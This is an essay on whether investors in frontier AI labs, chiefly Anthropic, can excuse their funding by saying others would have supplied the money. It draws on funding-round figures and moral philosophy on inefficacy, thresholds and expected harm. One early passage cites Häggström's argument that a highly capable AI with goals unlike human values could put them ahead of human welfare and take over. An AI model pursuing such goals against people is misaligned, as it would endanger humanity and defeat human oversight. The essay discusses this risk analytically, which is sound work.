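# Expected-difference and fair-share replies to the claim that AI lab funding would have happened anyway

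## How AI labs raise money and what it means to make no difference

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general AI models. Building and running these models takes a lot of computing power, and labs pay for much of it with investors' money. Some investors who believe the technology could do enormous harm sometimes defend an investment by saying that it added nothing to the danger, because someone else would have supplied the same money. Whether this defense succeeds depends partly on how share sales work, and partly on an old problem in moral philosophy about acts that seem to make no difference.

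### Rounds, offerings and where the cash goes

A private company raises money in funding rounds. In each round, it creates new shares and sells them to a fairly small group of investors at a negotiated price. Usually one or a few lead investors settle the terms and provide much of the money. Rounds are lettered in order, so a Series A comes early in a company's life and a Series H comes late.

Anthropic's funding rounds grew more than 500-fold in five years. Anthropic (2021) announced a Series A of $124 million on May 28, 2021, to pay for research on large AI systems that people can steer and interpret. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021), and the other backers included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. On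 May 28, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a Series H of $65 billion. That round valued the company at $965 billion "post-money", meaning including the new cash, so the $65 billion bought a little under 7% of it. The total included $15 billion that cloud providers had already announced, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion-dollar valuation* (2026).

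An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States, the company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. The main part of this filing is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks to potential buyers. Banks known as underwriters then collect orders, help set a price and allocate the shares.

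If investors order more shares than are on offer, the sale is oversubscribed, and some of them get fewer than they asked for, or none. Suppose a company offers 100 shares and receives orders for 300. If a buyer who would have received 10 drops out, the banks give those 10 to people who wanted more, and the company collects the same amount as long as the price doesn't change. Private rounds can be oversubscribed too. The investor's defense gets much of its plausibility from the fact that other buyers can replace one who drops out.

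It also matters who is selling. A buyer's cash reaches the lab only when the lab itself sells the shares. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 mixed the two kinds of sale, and the company made a separate private sale to seven technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, at the same $83 a share. The figures that Anthropic (2026) published at the closing break down as follows, before fees:

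| What investors bought | Number of shares | Amount | Who received the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the public offering | 1,103,351,354 | $91.6 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing holders' shares in the public offering | 23,648,646 | about $2.0 billion | The holders who sold |
| New shares in the private sale | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |

So about $117.6 billion went to the company, some 950 times the Series A.

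Once the shares trade on an exchange, a buyer usually pays another shareholder. Anthropic's stock closed its first day at $97.17, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). Someone who bought at that price paid $14.17 a share more than the IPO buyers, and none of the $97.17 went to Anthropic. The purchase can still help the company indirectly, because a high share price makes it cheaper to raise money later or pay staff in stock. But a buyer of old shares who says "my money never reached the lab" is right, and doesn't need the argument about what other investors would have done, which concerns new shares.

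### The risk, and what Anthropic told its investors

The harm at issue is the most extreme one that people expect from AI, in which humans lose control of a very capable system, or somebody misuses one, on a scale that could kill much or all of humanity. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) sets out the case for loss of control. He argues that it is possible to build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking that matter for taking over the world, and that developers could do so in the not-too-distant future. Unless they first make sure that its goals agree with human values, he argues, it may come to have very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. He considers the timing more open to reasonable debate than whether such a machine is possible.

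In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence is in the risk factors section, which begins on page 26 and to which the cover directs buyers. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. The concern is about developers building and running such systems without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, especially if someone misuses or weaponizes the systems or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic was reporting this concern rather than making a forecast, which would have been a stronger claim.

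Securities law requires companies to list risks, and a long list protects them if things go wrong, so a warning alone is weak evidence of what a company believes. But Anthropic's list was unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX.

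Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic acknowledged its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mills also put the company's computing commitments at $750 billion. These points suggest that an investor's money could add to the danger by buying computing power for more capable models, while the safeguards may lag behind.

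Estimates of how likely the worst outcome is vary, and all of them are personal judgments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, puts the probability that AI kills humans within the next decade at more than 10% (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). Outside the company, Häggström judged in August 2025 that the risk was well into double-digit percentages. These estimates cover AI development by all companies, so they don't measure how much risk one lab adds, let alone one funding round.

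Plenty of informed people reject such figures. Some think the chance of extinction is negligible. Others think that talk of it crowds out more pressing problems. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) makes a complaint closer to the second, in reply to a public statement on extinction risk that several AI executives had signed. It questioned whether the danger from AI was as pressing as the pandemic then still under way, the threat of nuclear war, or climate change. It also argued that if the executives really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centers at once. AI systems have become far more capable since the reply appeared in May 2023, but its challenge about consistency still applies, and an investor who accepts a figure like Amodei's faces a version of it.

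Anthropic holds that funding the right lab makes the world safer. According to Ortutay, the company presents its own IPO as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the reasoning from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the ground to developers who care less about safety. The lab is arguing that others would build the technology anyway, just as the investor argues that others would fund the lab anyway.

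Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether more money for a given lab raises or lowers the total risk. An investor who is confident that the money lowers the risk does not need the excuse that it made no difference, and could not use it without giving up the credit. The excuse matters to someone who thinks the money probably raises the risk, or at least might.

### Two ways to change nothing

Philosophers call the general difficulty the inefficacy problem. It is the puzzle of why an act is wrong when many such acts together do harm but no single one seems to change the outcome. In Walsh's example, shoppers collectively keep factory farms in business by buying bacon, but the farms are so large that one shopper who gives up bacon is unlikely to save a single pig. Every shopper can reason this way, and if they all keep buying bacon as a result, the farms stay in business.

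An act may seem to change nothing because its effect is tiny. The usual illustration is Derek Parfit's Drops of Water, which *What Is the Point of Helping?* takes as its starting point. Ten thousand wounded people lie thirsty in a desert, and each of ten thousand altruists has a pint of water. The altruists can pour their pints into a cart that carries the water to the wounded, who share it equally. Each pint gives each wounded person about a twentieth of a milliliter, roughly a drop, and nobody could feel the difference. Yet if all the altruists pour, everyone in the desert gets a full pint.

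In another version of the story, the cart holds only 10,000 pints and 12,000 altruists are waiting in line. If one goes home, the next in line pours instead, and the wounded receive as much as before. This is pre-emption, where one act makes no difference because someone else's similar act would have taken its place. It doesn't depend on a pint being small, since the same would hold if each altruist brought a barrel and the cart had room for only a few.

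In real share sales, one reason can apply without the other. Somebody who put $10,000 into new Anthropic shares in November 2026 supplied about one part in 12 million of what the company took in. That is a tiny effect, whether or not another buyer was waiting. Amazon's $5 billion was nearly 8% of the Series H, which is not tiny, so it could have made no difference only if others would have replaced it. An answer to the puzzle about tiny effects may therefore fail to refute the investor's defense. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) argues for a similar point about collective harms in general.

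*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) accepts the appeal to pre-emption when everyone else is certain to bring about the harm whatever one person does. In that case, it argues, there is no point in that person holding back alone, and the fault lies with the others. The puzzle becomes serious when each member of a group acts rightly by the moral theory in question and the group still produces the harm. Investors in an oversubscribed round can easily be in that position, since those who would have replaced any one of them could also claim that their own money would have been replaced.

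Both reasons speak of what an act will change, and an investor seldom knows that for sure when deciding. Expected difference is a measure made for this situation: the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the change an act would make times the probability that it makes it. Häggström works an example with the release of an AI model. Suppose the release has one chance in a million of killing all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise kills nobody:

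Expected difference = (0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 deaths) + (0.999999 × 0 deaths)

Expected difference = 8,000 deaths

Häggström gives such a result serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large harms.

*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a response to the philosopher Julia Nefsky's survey of the problem, repeats her distinction between an extremely small chance of a large effect, as with a vote that might decide an election, and a chance of making only a very tiny difference. Either can yield an expected difference above zero. The philosopher Shelly Kagan built a well-known argument on the first kind of case.

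The possibility of replacement lowers the expected difference an investment makes. Suppose an investment would carry the same one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone if nobody else would have made it, but there is a 99% chance that another buyer would have stepped in with identical results. The chance that this investor's money decides the outcome falls to one in a hundred million, and the expected difference falls from 8,000 deaths to 80. These inputs are invented, and real ones are hard to find. But the arithmetic shows that the investor can say the money made no difference at all only if replacement is certain and complete.

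The replaceability claim is that others would have supplied the money if this investor had not, so the investment made no difference. One reply is that even a small chance that the investment changes the outcome carries an expected harm, which may be large when the outcome is this bad. The other is that people who jointly fund a risk are each responsible for a share of it, whether or not any one of them changed the outcome.

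## The claim that the money would have come anyway

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's Series A in 2021, fears AI but has helped fund it. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups in the hope of steering AI toward safety, and was an early backer and board member of DeepMind before Google bought it. He summed up his approach as wanting "to displace money that doesn't care". This assumes that investors who don't care about safety are ready to fund the same companies. If a funding round is limited in size, each dollar from a worried investor then keeps out a dollar from someone who isn't worried.

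### Tallinn invested and Dai declined

Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the beginning. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but also that "this is proliferation", since one more competitor might speed everyone up. He still led the round, but he didn't take a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted to represent his worries. By 2023 he thought the strategy had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded didn't sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research. He still rated Anthropic as far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

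People often ask Tallinn why he invests in something he is afraid of. In a public online discussion in 2025, he answered that "prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds". He wrote that in most alternative scenarios, venture capital funds would have backed Anthropic from the start, as they backed several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI. (Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them at a large profit.) So he thought his critics were wrong to imply that AI would have arrived much more slowly without him. One critic suggested that Anthropic would have had more trouble starting up if he and Dustin Moskovitz had not invested. Tallinn replied that it would certainly have raised an equivalent amount, perhaps at a better valuation. He guessed that the founders didn't want venture investors' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

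In his defense, he also said that he gives the proceeds to AI safety work. He granted that the criticism is fair if an investor should reason as though choosing a policy for all similar investors.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, turned down an invitation to invest in the same round. Dai mainly wanted to avoid adding to the risk of extinction, and thought investing would add to it mostly by endorsing the company. Anthropic had invited people from the rationalist and effective altruism movements, two overlapping groups in which worry about AI is common, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit approval. Investing would have signaled that starting another AI lab was a good idea and that Anthropic's leaders would be careful enough, and Dai didn't believe either claim.

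Dai had considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted people worried about extinction to hold it to account. But as Dai remembers it, small investors were to put their money into a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold one investment, and the vehicle's manager would cast all the votes. Dai accepted that startups commonly do this, but pointed out that some arrangements let the investors vote. Dai also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, since a stake in Anthropic might bias what its owner thought and said about the company.

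The earliest public mention of this decision that Dai could point to is from 2023, two years after the round, so Dai gave the reasons from memory. The decision has cost Dai a great deal of money. Dai was asked about regrets when the stake would have grown several hundredfold and had none, partly because, in Dai's view, it is hard to find people to fund who won't end up doing more harm than good.

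Tallinn's point about venture capital doesn't answer Dai, because a venture fund could have replaced the cash but not the approval of someone known for worrying about extinction. Tallinn agreed that signaling approval was a real downside, and said it had given him pause at the time. But when he tried to imagine a world in which he had declined, it didn't seem obviously better to him.

### Early money and late money

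Another participant told Dai that it would have been fine to invest and then say publicly that the investment was not an endorsement. The participant argued that Dai's money would have been trivial beside Anthropic's other funding, that most other investors would never have considered Dai's choice, and that the founders would have ended up just as rich. This is the simplest form of the replaceability claim. It also mixes two dates, because Anthropic was planning a round at a $170 billion valuation when the comment appeared, but Dai had made the decision in 2021, when the whole round was $124 million.

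A second commenter objected that although many investors were interested by 2025, the early ones had made a much bigger difference. The commenter argued that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned with safety seemed to endorse it, so more money from such people would have brought in more talent. The commenter added that investors couldn't freely criticize the company, since critics get shut out of later funding rounds, and that a large stake gives its owner a financial reason to go easy on the lab. Still, the commenter allowed that at least one investor in Anthropic had plausibly made the right choice.

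Anthropic's early fundraising offers some evidence about how easily it could have replaced its first backers. Anj Midha, a founding investor who later became a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, has said that 21 of 22 venture capital firms turned the company down, according to the episode page for *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), from the venture capital podcast 20VC. Podcast Digest's summary of the episode, *The Early Days of Anthropic*, adds that most of these firms asked what GPT-3 was (OpenAI's leading language model at the time), and that the founders had hoped for $500 million before settling for about $100 million. The summary is unreliable on details, since it credits Amazon and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried with helping to close the round, when both invested later.

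If Midha's count is right, it is hard to reconcile with Tallinn's confidence that the company would have had no more trouble raising the money. But it doesn't refute him, because a company needs only a few willing investors, and one of the 22 firms did say yes. Some of the other backers might also have put in more. EconoTimes' *Eric Schmidt Joined Anthropic’s $124 Million Series A in 2021* notes that Anthropic has never disclosed how much Schmidt, one of those backers, invested. How much he would have added if Tallinn had dropped out is also unknown. Neither Midha nor Tallinn is neutral. Midha looks better if 21 firms missed a chance that he took, and Tallinn has less to answer for if others would have paid.

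Tallinn's claim is more plausible for the years since. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that two researchers who left Anthropic after barely a year raised $200 million for a new company, Mirendil, at a valuation of $1 billion. That is 60% more than Anthropic's entire Series A. But investors in 2026 had watched Anthropic's value rise for five years, so their eagerness is weak evidence of what investors would have done in 2021, without that record to look at.

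Tallinn's later conduct counts against the idea that an investor has to keep quiet. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he called for a moratorium on further training of AI models, with existing models staying in use. Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026) quotes him as saying that "that process needs to stop". A halt to training would directly hurt the business of Anthropic, which he still backed. But he was criticizing the whole industry, which may be easier than telling people not to fund or work for one company. He is also a billionaire who led the first round, and a small investor who depends on invitations might find it harder to speak.

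### George and the scientist who would replace him

The standard philosophical example of this defense is a case Bernard Williams published in 1973. George, a chemist, is offered a job researching chemical weapons, which he thinks nobody should develop. He needs the salary, and if he refuses, another scientist will take the job and pursue more dangerous research than he would. Williams meant the case as a criticism of utilitarianism, which seems to tell George to take the job and give his convictions little weight.

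Venkatesh simplifies the case to isolate the issue of replacement, assuming that the other scientist would do equivalent research and setting aside the salary and everything else. Venkatesh also assumes that George is right about the weapons and that it would be best if no scientist worked on them. Venkatesh then asks how an act-consequentialist, who thinks the moral status of an act depends entirely on the difference it makes to outcomes, can object to George's taking the job.

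It can't rest on George's contribution being too small to matter. Filling the post has a large effect, since it determines whether the research happens at all. But somebody is certain to fill the post whether or not George accepts, so the same research happens either way and the expected difference is zero.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that nobody dies if the post stays empty. Then:

Expected difference = deaths if George takes the job − (probability that someone replaces him × deaths if the replacement does the work)

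If George's research would lead to 1,000 deaths, and a replacement who was certain to step in would do research leading to the same number, the expected difference is 1,000 − (1 × 1,000) = 0. It is still zero with a million deaths on each side. An investor can therefore accept a very high estimate of the danger from AI and still claim that the investment added nothing to it.

A 99% chance that someone would replace George leaves 1% of the harm, which here is 10 deaths, as with the investment that another buyer would probably have made. If the replacement's work would also be 2% deadlier, the expected difference becomes 1,000 − (0.99 × 1,020), or about −10, and George saves lives on average by taking the job. Venkatesh suggests in a footnote that the possibility of a worse replacement, together with George's need for the salary, might cancel out the possibility that nobody replaces him, so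 that the expected difference stays at nil. Exact cancellation is possible but would be a coincidence, and any new information about the other candidates would upset it. Tallinn's wish to displace indifferent money is like the case of the worse replacement. An investor who says this is claiming to have done some good, and needs evidence that the replacement would have been worse.

The claim that someone else would have given the money is harder to answer than the claim that a contribution is too small to matter, because the usual answers to the second claim don't work on the first. If someone thinks a pint of water is too little to help 10,000 thirsty people, one answer is that small benefits add up. If each pint did nothing, 10,000 pints would do nothing either, yet they quench everyone's thirst. Another answer is that a small contribution might be the one that changes the outcome. Both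 answers point to a difference the person has overlooked, but there is no such difference when an equivalent replacement is certain.

The adding-up argument doesn't produce a contradiction here either. If 12,000 people line up with a pint each to fill the cart that holds 10,000 pints, each of the first 2,000 to leave makes no difference, but the next person to leave makes the cart a pint short. Filling the cart therefore still depends on enough people staying. Whether one person's excuse holds depends on how many others are still waiting, and investors in a funding round often don't know how many others are waiting to invest.

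Venkatesh argues that markets produce such cases all the time, and takes an example from the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account of the global clothing industry. Factories compete so closely on price that an owner who spends more on decent conditions loses orders to a harsher rival. A multinational that pays its suppliers more likewise loses out to other multinationals. Either way, the workers are no better off. Venkatesh also quotes the philosopher Felix Pinkert, who considers it very common in market economies for people to know that others would take over their transactions if they stopped.

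Carbon permits are closer to a share sale, because the total supply is fixed. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, a government issues a limited number of permits to emit carbon dioxide, which firms trade. If one household uses less energy, its suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms buy the spare permits and emit the carbon instead. Some environmentalists therefore buy permits and never use them. An investor can't do the same with a place in a funding round, because taking the place means paying the lab.

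Venkatesh doesn't think that replacement completely cancels out a household's emissions cuts. Many emissions need no permit, and some fossil fuel may stay in the ground. Cutting one's emissions by a tonne probably still cuts the world's total, but by less than a tonne. The philosopher John Broome estimated the expected harm of a drive in an SUV at $1, and Venkatesh argues that the true figure must be lower. If other people emitted half of what a driver avoided emitting, the figure would be 50 cents. A funding round is likely to be similar, with other investors replacing part of what one investor withholds.

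### What "anyway" has to mean

The claim that a lab would have got the money anyway contains at least four claims. The table gives an invented example of how each could be false.

| What would have been the same | How it could turn out false |
|---|---|
| The sum | Without its lead investor, a $124 million round closes at $80 million, and the lab buys less computing power |
| The time | The lab raises the full sum, but nine months later |
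| The terms | The new lead investor takes a board seat and pushes for faster product releases |
| The consequences | The same cash arrives on the same day at the same price, but some researchers don't join because nobody they trust has backed the lab |

The claim that an investment made no difference requires all four to be true, because if any one is false, the investment made a difference. An investor might answer that only the consequences matter morally, and that a delay or a different board member is harmless if the risk ends up the same. That is correct, but nobody can observe the risk in a world where the investor stayed out. People therefore usually argue that the consequences would have been the same because the sum, the time and the terms would have been the same, and doubts about those weaken the conclusion.

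Four claims are also harder to be sure of than one. If an investor is 90% confident of the first claim, and 90% confident of each later claim given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. That leaves roughly one chance in three that the investment changed something, for better or worse.

Tallinn clearly asserts the first two, saying that Anthropic would have raised an equivalent sum and that venture funds would have backed it from the start. Midha's account casts doubt on both, because a company that had been refused 21 times might have needed months to replace its lead investor, or accepted less money. But the critic who had suggested that Anthropic would have struggled without Tallinn came around to his view, accepting that the company could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture funds at the time.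 The commenter who stressed early investors did not say how much smaller or later the round would have been.

Tallinn's own account suggests that the terms would have been different with venture capital. He thinks the founders might have got a better price. Dai remembers the round as valuing Anthropic at $1 billion, and if that figure included the new cash, $124 million bought 12.4% of the company. At $1.5 billion, the same sum would have bought about 8.3%, leaving the founders with more. But Tallinn also thinks the founders preferred investors like him because they wanted to limit the influence of the profit motive. If he is right, venture capital would have given Anthropic owners with different aims.

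Tallinn doesn't claim that the consequences would have been the same, only that a world in which he declined isn't obviously better. He finds it plausible, though unclear, that having investors like him helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. It is also hard to see why anyone would displace money from indifferent investors without expecting a different result. The critics' strongest objections are about these consequences. Dai's worry about endorsement and the second commenter's argument about talent would both apply even if another investor had sent the same $124 million on the same day.

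The full claim therefore fits some investors much better than others. Someone who bought $10,000 of new shares in Anthropic's public offering negotiated nothing, and no researcher took a job there because of that purchase. For that buyer, the claim depends almost entirely on whether the banks had other orders to fill. In 2021, Tallinn was deciding whether to lead the first round of a company with no track record, and his investment brought his reputation as well as his money.

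## Why a small chance of tipping a large harm counts

An investor who isn't sure that somebody else would have paid can use a simpler excuse, that one investment is too small to change what a lab does. Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion from share sales in November 2026, and it is hard to believe that it would have trained a different model with $10 million less. Philosophers have answered the same excuse in writing about voting and eating meat. They argue that an act that will almost certainly change nothing may still have a small chance of changing a great deal, and that this chance counts.

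Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, gave a short version of the answer, in reply to writers who thought that a utilitarian should ignore very small chances. He used an estimate that one vote has about one chance in 100 million of deciding an American presidential election, and took the number of Americans as 200 million. If the better candidate's victory would bring the average American a net benefit of *b*, then:

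Expected benefit of voting = (*b* × 200,000,000) ÷ 100,000,000 = 2*b*

Voting is therefore worthwhile for someone who cares about everyone equally if *b* is more than half of what they give up to vote, because the number of people who benefit makes up for the small chance of tipping the result.

Meat eaters have a similar excuse. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, Singer (1980) describes opponents who grant that the world would be better without factory farms but deny that this gives any one person a utilitarian reason to stop buying from them. Later writers count Singer among the first to answer by pointing to thresholds, though the fullest statement of that answer came three decades later.

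### Kagan's butcher

In a threshold case, harm rises in steps, so most contributions change nothing and a few change a great deal. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, illustrates this with a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The butcher doesn't care whether he has sold 7 chickens or 23. But when he has sold 25 he orders another crate, and the farm raises and slaughters 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order:

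Expected harm = 1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the crate makes no difference to the result. If every *n*-th purchase triggers an order for *n* chickens, the expected harm is 1/*n* × *n*, which is always one chicken. So a shopper can work out the expected harm without knowing where the thresholds are. (Slack in the supply chain may push the true figure below one, as the philosopher Mark Budolfson argues.)

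Kagan then corrects a simplification. A contribution is pivotal if the total would have fallen short of a threshold without it. On a day when the shop sells exactly 25 chickens, all 25 purchases are pivotal, including the first, because the butcher would not have placed the order if any one customer had stayed away. On a day when it sells 67, no purchase is pivotal, because the butcher orders two crates whether he sells 66 or 67. Even the customer who bought the fiftieth chicken changed nothing, since the next customer would have bought the fiftieth instead. A shopper who has no idea what the day's total will be should still put the chance of being pivotal at 1 in 25.

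This argument depends on the shopper not knowing how many other people will buy a chicken. Kagan imagines a phone call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove that exactly 66 other people will buy one today. The sixty-seventh purchase then has an expected harm of zero, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist can't object to it unless it encourages other people to eat more chicken.

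A result of exactly one unit also requires the order to match the number of purchases that triggered it. In a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, a restaurant flavors its chocolate mousse with a chemical that it can get only by torturing puppies. In *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, Aylsworth and Pham (2020) consider a version in which the manager tortures one puppy for every ten orders, so each order has an expected harm of a tenth of a puppy's suffering. A consequentialist will condemn the order if that harm outweighs the extra pleasure of eating mousse instead of a vegan chocolate bar. Aylsworth and Pham conclude that the threshold argument can't give a verdict that holds in every case. They are right that an expected harm above zero doesn't settle whether an act is wrong, because the benefits may be greater.

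### A billion-dollar block of computing power

Suppose that a lab buys computing power only in blocks that cost $1 billion each, and spends all its new money on them. One investor is considering putting in $10 million. If the other investors provide $64.995 billion, the lab can buy 64 blocks without this investor and 65 with the extra money. If they provide $64.5 billion, it buys 64 either way. The investor doesn't know what the others will provide, and $10 million covers 1% of the distance from one block to the next:

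Chance of tipping a block = $10 million ÷ $1 billion = 1%

Expected extra computing power = 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

As with the crates, the size of the block cancels out:

| Price of a block | Chance that $10 million tips one | Expected extra computing power |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | $10 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million |

Estimating deaths from computing power requires another number, which nobody has measured. Suppose, for illustration, that each billion-dollar block raises the probability that AI kills all 8 billion people by one in 100,000. The investment then raises it by 1% of that on average, or one in 10 million, so the expected harm is 800 deaths. An investor who puts in $5 billion, as Amazon did in Anthropic's Series H, pays for five whole blocks and so can't argue that the money had only a small chance of adding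 one.

The example assumes that the lab spends the money on computing power, not on salaries or a cash reserve. It also assumes that more computing power makes a catastrophe more likely, which an investor who trusts the lab to make AI safer would deny. Each block has to add about the same amount of danger, or the average will be misleading. Finally, the example assumes that the lab can't cover a small shortfall by borrowing or delaying another purchase, though a real company probably would if it were $5 million short of a billion.

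This reasoning also assumes that the investor doesn't know how close the lab is to its next block. That assumption is reasonable for a member of the public who buys a few shares. A lead investor who has seen the budget is more like the shopper who got the phone call, and may know that the chance is close to zero. The chance could also be close to one, if the lab has said it needs exactly this sum to sign a contract.

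The most doubtful assumption is that nobody else fills the gap. Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, make a similar point about charity. They break down the good that a donated dollar does into factors that multiply together:

Good per dollar = (good per unit of activity) × (activity per dollar of budget) × (budget per dollar donated)

If a charity's budget doesn't grow when someone gives, the last factor is zero and so is the product, however good the charity's work is. For an investor, the last factor is how much the lab's total funding rises per dollar invested. When a customer leaves Kagan's shop without a chicken, the day's sales fall by one, because nobody else buys an extra chicken as a result. When an investor stays out of an oversubscribed share sale, the lab's total funding may not fall at all.

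The threshold argument answers the excuse that an investment is small, but it doesn't show that the money wasn't replaceable. Still, an investor can't escape the argument by being nearly certain that the money makes no difference. Norcross (2020) points out that a person who buys a chicken sandwich escapes it only if the probability that the purchase has any effect is exactly zero.

### Must there be a threshold?

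Kagan argues more broadly that whenever many acts together do harm, at least some of them must make a difference on their own. Cases in which each contribution is too small for anyone to notice seem to refute this. Kagan adapts one such case from Parfit, in which a victim is wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. The victim feels no pain when every switch is off and is in agony when they are all on. But each switch adds so little current that he apparently can't tell whether one more person has flipped theirs.

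Kagan asks what the victim would say at each setting if asked whether he was in pain. He says no at the start. If no switch changed how he felt, he would still say no at the end. Since he doesn't, at least one switch must change how he feels. The change may be slight. For example, he might report mild discomfort ten times out of a hundred at one setting and eleven times at the next. Nobody knows which switches make a difference, so each person has some chance of flipping one that does, and the calculation from the butcher example applies here too.

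Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, had reasoned in a similar way about the Drops of Water, in which altruists pour pints of water into a shared cart for wounded people in a desert. In his version there are 1,000 altruists and 1,000 wounded, and 100 altruists have already poured. If thirst can't become less painful unless the sufferer could notice the change, then each person's thirst is at least as bad after 101 pints as after 100, and so on up to 1,000. A full pint each would then relieve thirst no better than a tenth of a pint each. Parfit finds this absurd and concludes that pain can ease by an amount too small to notice, so every pint can help a little.

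In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky objected that he treats a version of the sorites paradox as if it were a simple proof that boundaries can't be vague. In the sorites paradox, removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Philosophers disagree about what this shows. Nefsky also questions whether a change in what the victim reports is a perfect guide to a change in what he feels.

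In her fishing example, everyone in a village takes one fish too many from the lake, and the fish population loses its ability to recover. But there may be no sharp threshold between a population with a healthy ability to recover and one without it, and so no particular fish whose removal crosses it. If there is no threshold, a villager who takes an extra fish doesn't have even a small chance of crossing one.

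In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that only the word "healthy" is vague here. The fish will leave a definite number of offspring, and each fish removed, or every few, makes the population's prospects a little worse. Nefsky had also described a meter that registers only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. When it jumps to one kilovolt, the cause may be a random disturbance and not the latest increase. Chappell replies that, given that disturbance, the meter would still have jumped at some lowest voltage, so some earlier increase made the difference. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), he adds that a threshold can be determinate even if it depends on luck and is impossible to locate.

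Another reply uses neither the heap nor the victim's reports. In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett imagines 10,000 thirsty travelers on a staircase of 10,000 steps, with one canteen on each step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Before anyone drinks, the traveler on the bottom step suggests that she move to the top and everyone else move down one. Each of the others would lose a single drop, and she would gain almost a pint. If a single drop can never affect anyone's suffering, the move leaves none of the others worse off, so total suffering must fall.

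Yet the canteens are the same as before, with one traveler at each. If the travelers all suffer from thirst in the same way, changing places can't have reduced their total suffering. They could also repeat the move 10,000 times and end up where they began, although every move was supposed to be an improvement. Barnett concludes that a drop must be able to make a difference. His argument is harder to resist than Kagan's because it doesn't depend on what people say about their pain. Its only assumption is that suffering falls if one person gains a lot and nobody else suffers more.

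Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks that Nefsky exposed serious flaws in Kagan's argument without showing that its conclusion is false. He argues that three of the leading theories of vagueness each imply that every collective harm has a threshold, which would make Kagan's conclusion right despite those flaws.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden also defends much of the conclusion on other grounds. The last setting of the torture machine is more painful than the first, which would be impossible if each setting were exactly as painful as the one before. So at least two neighboring settings must differ in how painful they are, even if the victim can't tell them apart. But Hedden finds exceptions. Suppose infinitely many people each hold a switch, and a catastrophe happens only if infinitely many of them flip theirs. No single person can turn a finite number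 of flips into an infinite one, so each person's chance of making the difference is zero. This exception doesn't apply to investors, because there are finitely many of them.

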